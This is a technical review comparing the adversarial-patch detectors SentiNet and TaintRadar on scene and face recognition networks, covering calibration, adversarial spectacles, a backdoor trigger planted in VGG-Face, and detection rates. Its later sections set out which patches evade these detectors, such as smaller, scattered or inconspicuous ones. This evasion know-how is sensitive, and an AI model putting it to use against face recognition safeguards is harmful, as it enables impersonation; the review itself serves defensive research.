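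In the clean photograph, the first region covers most of Ben's face, and filling it drops him to fourth place. A detector that stopped after the first filling would measure a ranking change of 3 for both photographs and couldn't tell them apart. TaintRadar continues with Dev and Carla, whose logits have risen by 4 and 2. Suppose Dev's mask covers the eyes and nose, and Carla's covers the nose and jaw. TaintRadar fills only the overlap, the nose. Ben's logit falls from 12 to 10, but he stays in first place, so the ranking change is 0.

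The result depends on K. If TaintRadar used only Dev's mask, it would cover Ben's eyes as well as his nose, and Ben's rank might drop. If it used the masks of all four other labels in the attacked photograph, a single odd mask could remove part of the frames from the intersection. Ella's mask might be elsewhere, for example, because her logit rose by only 1, so the frames were hardly suppressing it.

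### Setting K and the threshold from clean photographs

An operator can choose both parameters, K and ΔR, without having seen an attack. To demonstrate this, Li and colleagues ran TaintRadar on 200 random photographs from ImageNet with many combinations of the two and recorded how often it raised a false alarm.

With a small K, the intersection in clean photographs is often large, and the FPR is high. Increasing K lowers the FPR until it levels off near its minimum. Increasing K further barely helps on clean images, but it keeps shrinking the region that TaintRadar covers in attacked ones, so TaintRadar catches fewer patches. The value at which the FPR levels off is therefore a natural upper limit for K.

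Within that limit, K and ΔR compensate for each other. A larger ΔR prevents some false alarms, which allows a smaller K at the same FPR. For a chosen FPR, Li and colleagues use the smallest ΔR that can meet it. They reason that moderate changes in K have little effect on how well TaintRadar catches attacks, whereas a small ΔR lets it flag patches whose labels fall only a few places.

They used a target of 6% for both scenes and faces, and arrived at quite different settings.

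| | Scenes | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG-16 | VGG-Face |
| Labels | 1,000 | 2,622 |
| Clean images used for calibration | 200 | 200 (20 people, ten images each) |
| K | 9 | 13 |
| Threshold ΔR | 2 | 13 |
| Smallest fall that raises an alarm | 3 places | 14 places |
| Filling pattern | Random noise | Average face |
| FPR on other clean images | 6.25% of 400 | 5.50% of 200 |

On faces, the predicted label can fall to 14th place without raising an alarm. Since the procedure picks the smallest workable threshold, this suggests that lower values produced too many false alarms at any reasonable K. The longer list of labels partly explains the higher threshold. A fall of 14 places is about 0.5% of the list for VGG-Face, and a fall of three is 0.3% for ImageNet, so the gap is proportionally smaller. Faces also resemble each other more than the objects in ImageNet do. When the detector hides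 part of a face, the labels of several similar-looking people may overtake the correct one, even if the scores have moved only slightly. The larger K is consistent with the arithmetic above, since more masks are needed to make the intersection small when they overlap heavily on clean images.

The filling differs because noise in the middle of a face would not look like a face. Li and colleagues averaged all the images in the VGG-Face dataset and copied the matching part of this average into the covered region. This gives the model ordinary facial features in roughly the right place. The photographs must be aligned, because the average eyes could end up on the forehead if the head is tilted.

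A 6% FPR on 200 images corresponds to 12 false alarms, which is a small number for setting two parameters. The standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be 4% or 8%. The uncertainty is greater for faces, because ten photographs of one person are likely to give similar results. The rates on other clean images were reassuringly close to the target in both cases, but those images came from the same datasets as the calibration images, so an operator would have to repeat the calibration with footage from their own camera.

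A 6% false alarm rate would also be too high for many uses. The operator can set a lower target, and in the scene tests, halving it to 3% lowered the TPR by at most four percentage points.

### Tests on scenes and on a printed patch

If the removal test works as intended, it should catch a patch whether or not the patch would fool the model on other pictures. Li and colleagues checked this with their toaster patches made from one, four or sixteen photographs. For medium-sized patches in the lower right corner, TaintRadar's TPR was 97.95%, 99.74% and 97.94%, respectively. SentiNet's rate rose with the number of photographs, but TaintRadar's showed no upward trend.

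These were inserted digitally. For a physical test, Li and colleagues followed a demonstration from *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the toaster sticker. In that demonstration, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put the sticker on the table, VGG-16 classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence, although the banana was still in full view.

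Li and colleagues filmed ten videos of a banana, five with a printed patch next to it and five without, changing the positions and orientations between videos. Without a detector, VGG-16 correctly classified all 600 frames without the patch but classified 598 of the 600 frames with the patch as "toaster".

TaintRadar used the scene settings from the digital tests, with no adjustment for the camera. It flagged 530 of the 598 successful attack frames (88.63%) and raised one false alarm in the 600 clean frames, a false positive rate of 0.17%.

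The low FPR is weak evidence about other scenes, because all 600 clean frames show the same banana, which VGG-16 recognised every time, and consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical. The 6.25% FPR on 400 different ImageNet photographs is a much better guide to what an operator should expect. The TPR is more informative, because it shows that the method still works when the patch is printed and filmed, though the rate is roughly ten percentage points below the best digital results. The patch's apparent size, its angle to the camera and the printing could all have contributed to that loss, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

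Li and colleagues suggest combining five consecutive frames to improve the result. If misses were independent, a majority vote over five frames would catch about 98.8% of attacks. As with SentiNet, voting would help less if the misses came in long runs, and the total for the five videos doesn't show whether they did.

### The conditions the removal test relies on

The first condition is that the patch leaves the original object visible. TaintRadar finds the suppressed labels by covering the patch and checking which logits rise, which they can only do if something in the picture supports those labels. If the sticker covered the banana completely, hiding the sticker would leave an empty table. The logit for "toaster" would probably still fall, but the K labels that rose most would be nearly arbitrary, and their masks might mark different positions for the sticker.

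This assumption is common in the field. In *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, a 2026 defence for object detectors, Wang, Ni and colleagues assume that a patch lies near the object or partly on it and doesn't hide it completely. In the scene tests, TaintRadar's TPR for the largest patches made from sixteen photographs and designed to work at several sizes was 88.27% in the lower right corner and 80.76% at random positions. Li and colleagues attribute such drops to patches that landed on the main object. Adversarial spectacles are an intermediate case because they hide some of the most informative part of the face but leave the nose, mouth and jaw in view.

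The method also relies on the patch suppressing many labels, and on this suppression being concentrated in the patch. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so an attack could in principle succeed just by raising the target's logit. For example, adding 10 to the logit for "toaster" has the same effect on the probabilities as subtracting 10 from all the other logits. But TaintRadar finds its second region entirely from suppression maps, which would show little if the patch only raised the target's logit.

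There is good reason to expect ordinary attacks to suppress rival labels. Brown and colleagues optimised their patch to maximise the logarithm of the target's probability, so the derivatives of log s_y given above apply, with T = 1. This objective rewards the attacker for raising the target and for lowering each rival in proportion to its probability. The reward is therefore greatest for lowering the strongest rivals, which are usually the labels for what is really in the picture. The same is true of spectacles optimised to raise a target's probability. So the assumption follows from how attackers normally make patches, but they could use a different objective.

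The filling also has to be neutral, removing the region's influence without adding any of its own, but the evidence on this is less favourable. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 × 16 squares in ImageNet photographs and found that a convolutional network soon changed its answers, even when they hid the least salient squares first. The network labelled a photograph of a flatworm a "crossword puzzle", a "jigsaw puzzle" or a "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most answers had little to do with what was still visible.

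Jain and colleagues found the same effect in a version of VGG-16, the architecture that TaintRadar protects in the scene tests. Replacing the black squares with the dataset's average colour or with randomly coloured pixels, which is essentially TaintRadar's noise filling, gave similar results. Blurring those areas instead reduced the effect but left some of their content visible. This would be risky for a detector, because a blurred patch might keep some of its influence.

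More recent work on medical images supports this. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain scan that a model correctly classified as showing a tumour. When they masked irrelevant parts of the scan, the classification changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They found that this bias grew with the share of the image they masked. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports that the results of removal tests changed with the value used to fill the removed parts. The paper concludes that it is unclear which values are truly neutral, and it stops treating such tests as a meaningful measure of explanation quality.

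This doesn't invalidate TaintRadar. First, TaintRadar covers a small intersection, usually in one place, whereas Jain and colleagues' network seemed to respond to the pattern formed by many scattered squares. The effect was weaker when they used very large squares. Second, calibration corrects for part of the bias, because TaintRadar fills the clean calibration images in the same way. If noise tends to push the correct label down two places, calibration will set a higher threshold or a larger K. TaintRadar then misses attacks with labels that fall only slightly further than that, so a poor filling may cause missed patches even when the FPR looks acceptable.

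A better filling could recover some of those. Li and colleagues suggest painting in plausible content with a generative network, which they expect would reduce false alarms, but they left this for future work. Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's output with a linear transformation that maps the logits of partly covered images back towards the answers for the uncovered ones. They fit a separate transformation for each share of the image covered. For a model with as many labels as VGG-Face, the full version would have about 6.9 million parameters, so an operator would probably need the reduced version that they suggest for models with many labels.

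Finally, TaintRadar needs enough labels to rank. With N labels, the largest possible ranking change is N − 1. With the settings used for faces, TaintRadar raises an alarm only when a label falls at least 14 places, so it would never raise one on a system with 14 or fewer people enrolled. K = 13 also requires at least 13 labels besides the predicted one. A small office would need a much lower alarm threshold and a much lower K, and with few possible ranking changes, it would be harder to find a threshold that separates clean photographs from attacks.

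TaintRadar might still work on systems that compare embeddings, even though they have no logits. Selvaraju and colleagues note that Grad-CAM works for any output with a gradient, so a developer could compute the maps from the cosine similarity to each stored face and rank the faces by that similarity. This would suit identification against a large database. Verification compares the photograph with a single stored face, so there is nothing to rank unless the operator adds other people's faces for comparison. Li and colleagues tested TaintRadar only on networks with a fixed list of labels.

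## How many attacks on faces do the two detectors catch?

Chou et al. and Li et al. both ran their main face experiment on a VGG-Face network, and the attacker tried to make the network identify people as the same celebrity, A.J. Buckley. SentiNet caught 99.2% of the successful attacks in Chou et al.'s experiment and 0.72% in Li et al.'s. The most likely reason is that Chou et al. used a trigger planted in a tampered network, which works on almost anyone's photograph, while Li et al. used spectacles fitted to individual wearers.

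| Detector | Network | Attack | Attempts that fooled the network | Flagged (TPR) | Clean images flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentiNet | VGG-Face, tampered with | Planted trigger, inserted digitally | 368 of 400 | 365 (99.2%) | 1 of 400 (0.25%) |
| SentiNet, rebuilt by Li and colleagues | VGG-Face, intact | Spectacles, inserted digitally | 978 of 1,000 | 7 (0.72%) | 2% |
| TaintRadar | VGG-Face, intact | Spectacles, inserted digitally | 978 of 1,000 | 718 (73.42%) | 11 of 200 (5.50%) |
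| TaintRadar | Retrained for 143 people | Printed spectacles, filmed | 648 of 1,095 frames | 517 (79.78%) | Not reported |

Li and colleagues mostly give percentages, so most of the counts in the last three rows are worked out from those.

### A trigger planted in the network

Another team had compromised the network in the first row before Chou and colleagues used it. That team chose some of its neurons, generated a small square pattern from them, and adjusted the network's weights until the pattern produced the answer "A.J. Buckley". Chou and colleagues pasted the square into the bottom right corner of 400 photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection. SentiNet missed three of the 368 altered photographs that fooled the network. On the 400 original photographs, it raised one false alarm when its control pattern was random noise and two when it was a checkerboard.

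SentiNet is unusually well suited to detecting this attack. The trigger works on 92% of photographs, so when SentiNet pastes it onto clean faces, about nine in ten should be identified as Buckley. The corner is also well away from the eyes, nose and mouth, so the test faces stay recognisable when SentiNet fills it with noise. On the researchers' plot, the attacked photographs scored high on both of SentiNet's measurements, while regions from most clean photographs changed how few or none of the test faces were identified.

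An attacker who wears a patch to fool an unmodified network has to find a pattern that works with the existing weights, and usually has to place it near the eyes. Chou and colleagues didn't test any such patch on faces, so their 99.2% is good evidence that SentiNet detects planted triggers but weak evidence that it detects adversarial spectacles or stickers.

### Spectacles made for one wearer

For the spectacle test, Li and colleagues picked 20 of the 2,622 people whom VGG-Face recognises and took 50 aligned photographs of each. They adjusted the frames using Sharif and colleagues' method until the network gave Buckley a probability of 0.95.

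TaintRadar flagged 718 of the 978 successful attacks and missed 260, so 26% of all attempts fooled the network undetected. With SentiNet, about 97% did. SentiNet flagged a smaller share of attacked photographs (0.72%) than of clean ones (2%), so its alarms did not indicate that someone was wearing adversarial spectacles.

This comparison favours TaintRadar because the two detectors had different false positive rates. A looser threshold would have let SentiNet catch more attacks, but probably not many more. Li and colleagues found that the regions SentiNet cut out of the attacked photographs fooled the network on almost none of the test images. These photographs would therefore be at the bottom of SentiNet's plot, among the ordinary ones, where no threshold could separate them.

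The way the attacker makes the spectacles helps explain why other people's faces keep their own labels. A probability of 0.95 means that Buckley's exponentiated logit is 19 times the sum of everyone else's:

exp(z_Buckley) / Σ_others exp(z_j) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

The natural logarithm of 19 is about 2.9, so if the wearer is the only serious rival, the optimisation stops when Buckley is about three logits ahead. In the earlier invented example, where the wearer starts seven logits ahead of the target, the frames would shift the difference by about ten. With the same shift, someone who starts fifteen ahead would still be about five ahead. The shift for that person would probably be smaller, because the attacker chose the colours to work only with the first wearer's features.

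SentiNet may also have failed because its mask missed part of the frames or because the subtraction step removed them. It would then have been transplanting mostly skin, which would also give a result near zero. Pasting the exact frames onto other faces would show which explanation matters more, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

### How much SentiNet depends on a universal patch

Experiments on objects and road signs give more detail on this dependence. The table compares medium and large versions of Li and colleagues' toaster patches (0.3 and 0.4 on their scale), all placed in the bottom right corner.

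| Patch size | Photographs used to make it | Attempts that fooled the network | SentiNet TPR | TaintRadar TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1 | 97.50% | 81.28% | 97.95% |
| Medium | 4 | 97.25% | 99.48% | 99.74% |
| Medium | 16 | 96.00% | 100.00% | 97.94% |
| Large | 1 | 100.00% | 57.25% | 91.50% |
| Large | 4 | 100.00% | 97.49% | 97.24% |
| Large | 16 | 99.50% | 99.75% | 97.25% |

All of these patches fooled the network almost every time, so an attacker would see little difference between them. SentiNet's detection rate, however, depends heavily on the number of photographs. TaintRadar's detection rate for medium patches varies by only about seven images out of nearly 400.

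The large patches made from one photograph are the hardest for SentiNet to detect, and it misses over 40% of them. They score lower on both of SentiNet's measurements because they transfer less well to other images and their size reduces the network's confidence in the noise control.

With 16 photographs, SentiNet catches slightly more attacks than TaintRadar at both sizes. Its lead is wider for large patches designed to work at several sizes, where it catches 98.98% and TaintRadar catches 88.27%. TaintRadar's advantage in these tests is therefore mainly on patches that work for few images, a group that also includes spectacles.

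Toaster patches made using a single photograph are still far easier for SentiNet to detect than the spectacles were. A pattern can work fairly widely even if it wasn't designed to, and one that looks strongly like a toaster to the network probably works in many scenes. Spectacles also have to compete with another person's face directly around them.

*Demon in the Variant* (2019) provides a cleaner test because it removes the question of whether SentiNet's mask was at fault. The researchers poisoned networks that classify German road signs. In the ordinary version of the attack, a small trigger made the network give any sign the same wrong label. In the second version, they also added training images from other classes that carried the trigger but kept their correct labels, so that the trigger would work on only one class of sign. In one series of these networks, the trigger produced the wrong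 label for about 98% of signs from the chosen class and about 5% of the rest.

They then gave SentiNet the exact location of the trigger, so it didn't have to find it. With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, SentiNet wrongly flagged 0.08% of clean images for the ordinary trigger and 82.6% for the class-specific one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the rate rose from zero to 85.9%. Attacked images had moved to the bottom right of SentiNet's plot, where the harmless regions are.

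A pair of spectacles fitted to one wearer is much like the class-specific trigger, but for faces. A better heatmap would therefore probably not have prevented SentiNet's failure in Li and colleagues' test, although the heatmap may also have been poor.

SentiNet fails gradually between the two extremes. *Prompt Backdoors in Visual Prompt Learning* (2023) examined triggers hidden in visual prompts, which are learned pixel patterns that adapt a ready-made model to a new task. When the researchers weakened a trigger so that it worked in 61.56% of cases, SentiNet missed 37.10% of the attacked images.

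### The spectacles that TaintRadar misses

TaintRadar still misses about a quarter of the spectacles that fool VGG-Face, compared with about 2% of the medium corner patches on ImageNet.

One of the two possible causes Li and colleagues mention is the large salient region on clean faces, which forces the operator to set a high threshold and so lowers the TPR. At least 14 people must overtake Buckley before TaintRadar raises an alarm. If the intersection of the masks includes only part of the frames, only the wearer and a few similar-looking people might overtake him, and the attack would go undetected.

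The second possible cause is that spectacles hide the eyes, which leaves less of the face for the system to recover the correct name from. Li and colleagues think this matters little, because TaintRadar still caught 94% of attacks when a patch covered 20% of the critical region. However, that test used randomly placed patches on ImageNet scenes. A photograph of a dog with a sticker on its flank still shows the head, legs and tail, whereas an aligned portrait contains little besides the face. Without a breakdown of the 260 misses, it's hard to know how much each cause contributed.

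Finding the frames at all may also be a problem. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) tested face patches against Februus, another defence that locates an influential region with Grad-CAM, removes it and restores the image. The researchers found that the network's attention was spread over the key parts of the face both before and after the attack, instead of concentrating on the patch. They argue that a face network combines evidence from several areas, and that a patch changes only one. The finding doesn't transfer directly to TaintRadar, whose intersection of suppression maps is more selective than a single heatmap, but it does come from an independent team working on faces.

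### Three people in front of a camera

For the physical test, Li and colleagues retrained part of VGG-Face to recognise 143 people: 140 celebrities and three of the researchers. The retrained network correctly identified the person in 94.93% of held-out photographs. They used 30 photographs of each researcher to make that person a pair of spectacles, then filmed the wearers.

| Wearer | Frames | Frames that fooled the network | Flagged by TaintRadar | TPR |
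|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 385 | 19 | 13 | 68.42% |
| Second | 309 | 290 | 230 | 79.31% |
| Third | 401 | 339 | 274 | 80.83% |
| All three | 1,095 | 648 | 517 | 79.78% |

The paper lists 386 frames for the first wearer and 410 for the third, but its percentages are correct only for 385 and 401, so the table uses those counts. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.

Two people supplied 629 of the 648 frames in which the attack succeeded, so the overall detection rate of 79.78% almost entirely reflects their results. TaintRadar caught 13 of the first wearer's 19 frames, which is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 85% if each frame is an independent trial. Neighbouring video frames aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is wider. For judging whether TaintRadar works on different people with different spectacles, the sample size is closer to three than to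 648.

The printed and digital tests used different networks, wearers and spectacles, so the higher rate doesn't show that printed spectacles are easier to catch than digital ones. Li and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the smaller network, where they think covering part of a clean face does less harm.

They also give no false positive rate for this test and don't state which K and threshold they used, so the 79.78% figure is hard to interpret. It would be impressive if they kept the settings from VGG-Face, because the target that replaced Buckley would have had to fall 14 places on a list of 143, nearly a tenth of its length. It would be less impressive if they chose a lower threshold for the shorter list.

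The test shows that TaintRadar can catch printed spectacles on real faces. The second wearer still fooled both the network and the detector in 60 of 309 frames (19%), and the third in 65 of 401 (16%).

### How precise the rates are

TaintRadar raised 11 false alarms on 200 clean photographs, a rate of 5.5% with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. An operator who expected one false alarm in 18 photographs could therefore see a rate as high as one in ten or as low as one in 32 even if the detector were working normally. The interval would be wider if these photographs, like the calibration set, included ten of each person.

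The 73.42% looks more secure, because it comes from 978 attacks. Treating those as independent gives an interval of about 71% to 76%. But they involve only 20 wearers, with around 49 successful attacks each, and some faces are probably easier to protect than others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a design effect, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same person:

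design effect = 1 + (m − 1) · ρ

Li and colleagues don't report ρ. If we assume a modest value of 0.1, the design effect is 5.8. The 978 attacks are then equivalent to about 170 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 67% to 80%.

No formula accounts for the choice of target. Every digital attack in the spectacle test targeted Buckley, but Sharif and colleagues found that the success of their spectacles varied enormously depending on who wore them and who the target was. The difficulty of detection may vary too, because a target who resembles the wearer needs a smaller change in the scores and might fall fewer places in the ranking when TaintRadar covers the frames.

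Chou and colleagues' rates have narrower margins of error. Their 365 out of 368 implies a TPR of about 98% or more, and one false alarm in 400 is compatible with an FPR of up to about 1.4%. All these margins are far too small to explain the gap of more than 70 percentage points between SentiNet and TaintRadar on spectacles.

### Has anyone repeated these tests?

No independent team appears to have published a rerun of TaintRadar, on faces or on anything else. All of its results come from its designers, who also produced the 0.72% figure for SentiNet. Wang and colleagues describe both detectors in their survey but don't retest them. They also note that research on physical attacks against face recognition has no unified evaluation framework or standard metrics, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

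Other teams have rerun SentiNet, though mostly on objects and signs. *Demon in the Variant* confirmed that it works very well against ordinary planted triggers. *Jujutsu* (2021), which introduced a later patch detector, found SentiNet much weaker against adversarial patches on an intact ImageNet network. It caught 73.04% of them with a false positive rate of 7.66%, compared with 98.5% and 4.8% in Chou and colleagues' own test.

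The patches in the rerun covered only 5% to 7% of the image, against about a quarter in the original. The *Jujutsu* researchers blame SentiNet's subtraction step, which deletes the patch whenever it lies in an area that the heatmaps for several labels share. They also describe SentiNet as pasting regions at random positions, whereas in Chou and colleagues' pseudocode the region appears to stay where it was, so the rerun may not match the original exactly. Still, its patches are close in size to Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames, which fill about 6.5% of the image. For a universal pattern of that size, 73% is probably a better starting estimate than 98.5%. Heatmaps also overlap more for different people than for different objects, so the subtraction step could delete more patches on faces.

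*MakeupAttack* (2024), a paper about planting triggers in face networks through make-up, comes closest to an independent check on faces. It reports results on photographs from VGGFace2, a large face dataset. SentiNet's heatmaps mostly highlighted the trigger when it was one of two older kinds, including the kind behind the yellow flower on stop signs. When the trigger was make-up, the heatmaps highlighted the face in general and failed to pick out the make-up. The first result supports the localisation step in Chou and colleagues' face experiment, but it doesn't test the transplant step that follows, or how well either step works against a patch on an intact face network.

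## Which patches escape because they break a detector's assumptions?

SentiNet and TaintRadar both rely on a patch being compact, leaving the main object visible and standing out on a heatmap. SentiNet also relies on the patch being small and working on other people's photographs, which is why it missed almost all of the spectacles designed for one wearer. A patch can break these assumptions even if its maker didn't know about either detector.

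### Large and small patches

SentiNet's control relies on most of a test image staying visible when noise fills the suspicious region. Chou and colleagues tested this assumption by enlarging an adversarial patch and making it more transparent. The network's average confidence on the noise-filled images fell as the patch grew. Patches with a size ratio above about 0.35 could drop below the decision boundary, where SentiNet treats them as harmless, and still fool the network about 90% of the time. The paper doesn't specify whether the ratio refers to area or width, but area fits its other results better, because SentiNet caught nearly all the patches that covered a quarter of the picture.

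The invented curve from the earlier example shows how such an effective patch can pass. At an average confidence of 0.90, a region lies outside the curve if it fools the model on more than 22% of the test images. At 0.25, it has to fool the model on more than 89%. At that lower confidence, a large patch that works 90% of the time is almost exactly on the curve, so SentiNet lets it through with either version of the tolerance d.

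It's debatable whether every large object that changes a network's answer is an attack. Chou and colleagues raise this question, citing Brown and colleagues' observation that a big enough picture of a real toaster has the same effect as the toaster patch. The network is correct in that case, because the image does mostly show a toaster. Similarly, if someone holds a life-size photograph of a celebrity in front of their own face, a face recognition system that returns the celebrity's name has read the image correctly. This is still impersonation, but the remedy is to check for a live face rather than a photograph.

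One way to decide whether an object is an attack is to compare its effect with that of an ordinary object of the same size in the same place. By this test, Zolfi and colleagues' printed face mask is clearly an attack, because ordinary masks had much less effect. The comparison doesn't always give a clear answer, however. In Kaznacheev and colleagues' digital tests, a piece of someone else's forehead often defeated FaceNet without any optimised pattern. SentiNet's control is a rough version of this comparison, but it uses noise, which may disrupt a face more than plain fabric would.

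Patches can also be too small for SentiNet to detect, as Li and colleagues found with their toaster patches. *Jujutsu* provides evidence of the same weakness on faces. Like SentiNet, its detector transplants a suspicious region onto other images, and the researchers tested it on a network trained to recognise 307 celebrities.

| Share of the image covered | Attempts that fooled the network | Successful attacks detected | Attempts that succeeded unnoticed |
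|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 99.40% | 99.10% | 0.9% |
| 6% | 96.62% | 95.16% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 83.22% | 69.09% | 25.7% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. The smallest patch fooled the network least often, but it was by far the most useful to an attacker because the detector missed almost a third of its successful attacks. Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames fall between the two larger sizes, so making them modestly smaller could make them much more useful to an attacker.

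### Patches over features that the network relies on

TaintRadar has no noise control, so large patches are a problem for it mainly when they hide the main object. Li and colleagues measured this by placing toaster patches either in the lower right corner, where they usually covered background, or at random positions.

| Patch | Photographs used to make it | TaintRadar TPR, corner | TaintRadar TPR, random position |
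|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, designed for one size | 1 | 97.95% | 95.19% |
| Medium, designed for one size | 4 | 99.74% | 98.47% |
| Medium, designed for one size | 16 | 97.94% | 95.10% |
| Large, designed for several sizes | 1 | 86.98% | 82.10% |
| Large, designed for several sizes | 4 | 94.13% | 88.92% |
| Large, designed for several sizes | 16 | 88.27% | 80.76% |

Random placement caused a drop of one to three percentage points for the medium patches and five to eight for the large ones. These drops are small, but many of the randomly placed patches must have missed the main object. Adversarial spectacles always cover the eyes, which VGG-Face relies on heavily. When TaintRadar fills in the frames with the eyes of an average face, it doesn't restore the wearer's own eyes, so the evidence for the correct identity stays weak.

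Li and colleagues expect this to explain few of the adversarial spectacles that the detector missed, because losing the eye region lowers the scores only for the wearer's label and related labels.

TaintRadar detects an attack if the target, A.J. Buckley, falls at least 14 places in VGG-Face's ranking, even if the wearer doesn't return to first place. If the filling removed all the evidence for Buckley and left him at a random place among the 2,622 names, he would stay in the top 14 only about 0.5% of the time. TaintRadar missed 26.6% of the successful attacks, so some evidence for Buckley must have survived in most of the misses. The mask may have left part of the frames uncovered, or the partly average face may have happened to resemble him.

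The hidden eyes could still contribute indirectly. Without them, the K labels that rise most after the first filling may belong to people who merely look like the average face, and their suppression masks may agree less about where the frames are. Li and colleagues don't report how often the masks covered the frames, a figure that would help test this.

A patch's position could also make SentiNet less effective, even if the patch is universal. SentiNet pastes a region onto each test face at the position where it found it, so its noise control for spectacles covers the eyes of every test face. Suppose this lowers the average confidence to 0.5, while a pattern in the corner leaves it at 0.9. The spectacles would have to fool more than about 73% of the test portraits to lie outside the invented curve, compared with 22% for the corner pattern. Chou and colleagues' face experiment doesn't reflect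 this effect, because its trigger was in the corner.

The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) notes that all saliency-based defences have a related problem, because the intended object may also be highly salient, as the eyes are on a face.

### Marks smaller than a heatmap cell

Neither detector can outline anything finer than the grid of the network's last convolutional layer. Li and colleagues describe this as a limitation of TaintRadar on road signs, where an attacker can use several small stickers that look like graffiti. Networks for road signs commonly shrink each picture to 32 × 32 pixels, which reduces a sticker to a few scattered pixels, much smaller than a heatmap cell. Li and colleagues conclude that such an attack no longer counts as localised for TaintRadar, and they leave the problem to future work.

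If a network shrank a 32 × 32 image by the same factor as VGG networks do, the heatmap would be a 2 × 2 grid, so the smallest possible mask would cover a quarter of the sign. *SLAP* (2020), a paper about attacks that project light onto objects, reports a similar problem with SentiNet. Grad-CAM's masks were unusable at a resolution of 4 × 4, where one cell covers 6.25% of the image, so the paper used XRAI instead, a saliency method that produces regions at the resolution of the input.

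Face networks usually take larger images, which makes the problem less severe but doesn't remove it. ArcFace models typically take 112 × 112 inputs and end in a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers about 2% of the image, four times the share of a cell in VGG-Face. Spectacle frames could fit into the area of three or four cells, but because they are thin and wide, they would touch more cells than that and share all of them with skin.

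Scattering a patch across the face as small marks makes the detector's mask include more unaltered skin. In a hypothetical example, ten marks of 6 × 6 pixels lie on a 224 × 224 portrait, each in a different cell of the 14 × 14 grid. The marks cover 360 pixels, but the ten cells cover 2,560, so even a mask that selected only those cells would be 86% unaltered skin. SentiNet would paste that skin onto the test portraits along with the marks, and TaintRadar would cover about seven times as much of the face as the attacker had changed.

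Detectors catch a patch in several pieces much more easily if each piece is large. SentiNet caught over 99% of attacks with two toaster patches. Li and colleagues put large patches in the left and right corners of 400 photographs, all of which then fooled the network, and TaintRadar caught 91.5% of them. That rate is between TaintRadar's rates for the two designs of a single large patch made from 16 photographs, so the second patch made no obvious difference. Unusual outlines weren't a serious problem either. TaintRadar caught 92.31% of 156 successful attacks with a star-shaped patch and 90.5% of 158 with a lightning-shaped one.

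Chou and colleagues list disjoint patches among the attacks that may challenge their detector, SentiNet, and suggest finer saliency methods as a remedy. Results for other detectors support this concern. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) tested several of them on ImageNet photographs with one, two or four patches of 32 × 32 pixels. It measured accuracy over attacked and clean images together, counting only attacks that had fooled the network.

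| Detector | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 97.7% | 63.9% | 57.8% |
| Jedi | 89.1% | 83.0% | 80.0% |
| NAPGuard | 69.8% | 75.8% | 88.7% |

Themis finds areas of dense activity in the network's first layer, covers them one at a time and checks whether the network's prediction changes. It assumes that an image contains at most one patch. If there are four, covering one leaves the other three in place, so the prediction may not change. NAPGuard is a network trained to recognise patches by their appearance, so its task is easier when an image contains more of them.

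Byrd Victorica and colleagues didn't test SentiNet or TaintRadar. Both can keep several areas in one mask, which should protect them from Themis's problem. But their 15% cut-off is relative to the strongest point in the heatmap, so if one patch has far more influence than another, the mask may leave out the weaker one.

### Patches that a heatmap doesn't highlight

The most basic assumption is that a patch strong enough to change the system's answer will also dominate the heatmap. Dutta and Zhang (2025) challenge this assumption in *IAP* with patches that blend into the photograph. They designed the patches to be inconspicuous to people and to patch defences in general, rather than to evade SentiNet or TaintRadar.

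Twenty-eight people with a background in machine learning looked at pairs of clean and attacked images. They identified the attacked image in only 4.2% of cases when the patch was inconspicuous, compared with 94.5% for a more conventional patch with limited changes to each pixel. The inconspicuous patches covered 14% of the picture and still made four networks classify at least 99.1% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs as "toaster".

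Dutta and Zhang then used Grad-CAM to find the point of highest attention in each attacked image. On average, this point was outside the patch in about 70% of cases, ranging from 53.7% for ResNet-50 to 81.3% for the larger of two Swin Transformers, a newer type of image network. The share was about 73% for the smaller Swin Transformer and about 72% for VGG16.

A random point would fall outside a patch of this size about 86% of the time, so the patches may still attract some attention. But a detector that searched only around the peak would usually look in the wrong place.

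SentiNet and TaintRadar use a much larger area than the peak, so a patch could lie outside the peak and still be inside the mask. Dutta and Zhang didn't measure how often this happened. If the mask included both the patch and the real object, SentiNet would have a large region to transplant, and its noise control might make that region look harmless. TaintRadar builds its final mask from suppression maps, which could highlight the patch even when the ordinary heatmap doesn't.

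Dutta and Zhang also tested their patches against six defences, using ImageNet photographs and ResNet-50. The table shows the share of attacked images that the network still classified as "toaster" after each defence processed them, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | Ordinary visible patch (Brown and colleagues' method) | Visible noise patch (LaVAN) | Patch with limited pixel changes (MPGD) | Inconspicuous patch |
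|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 50.9% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 0.3% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 3.8% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 54.0% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | 35.5% | 53.2% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 39.8% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

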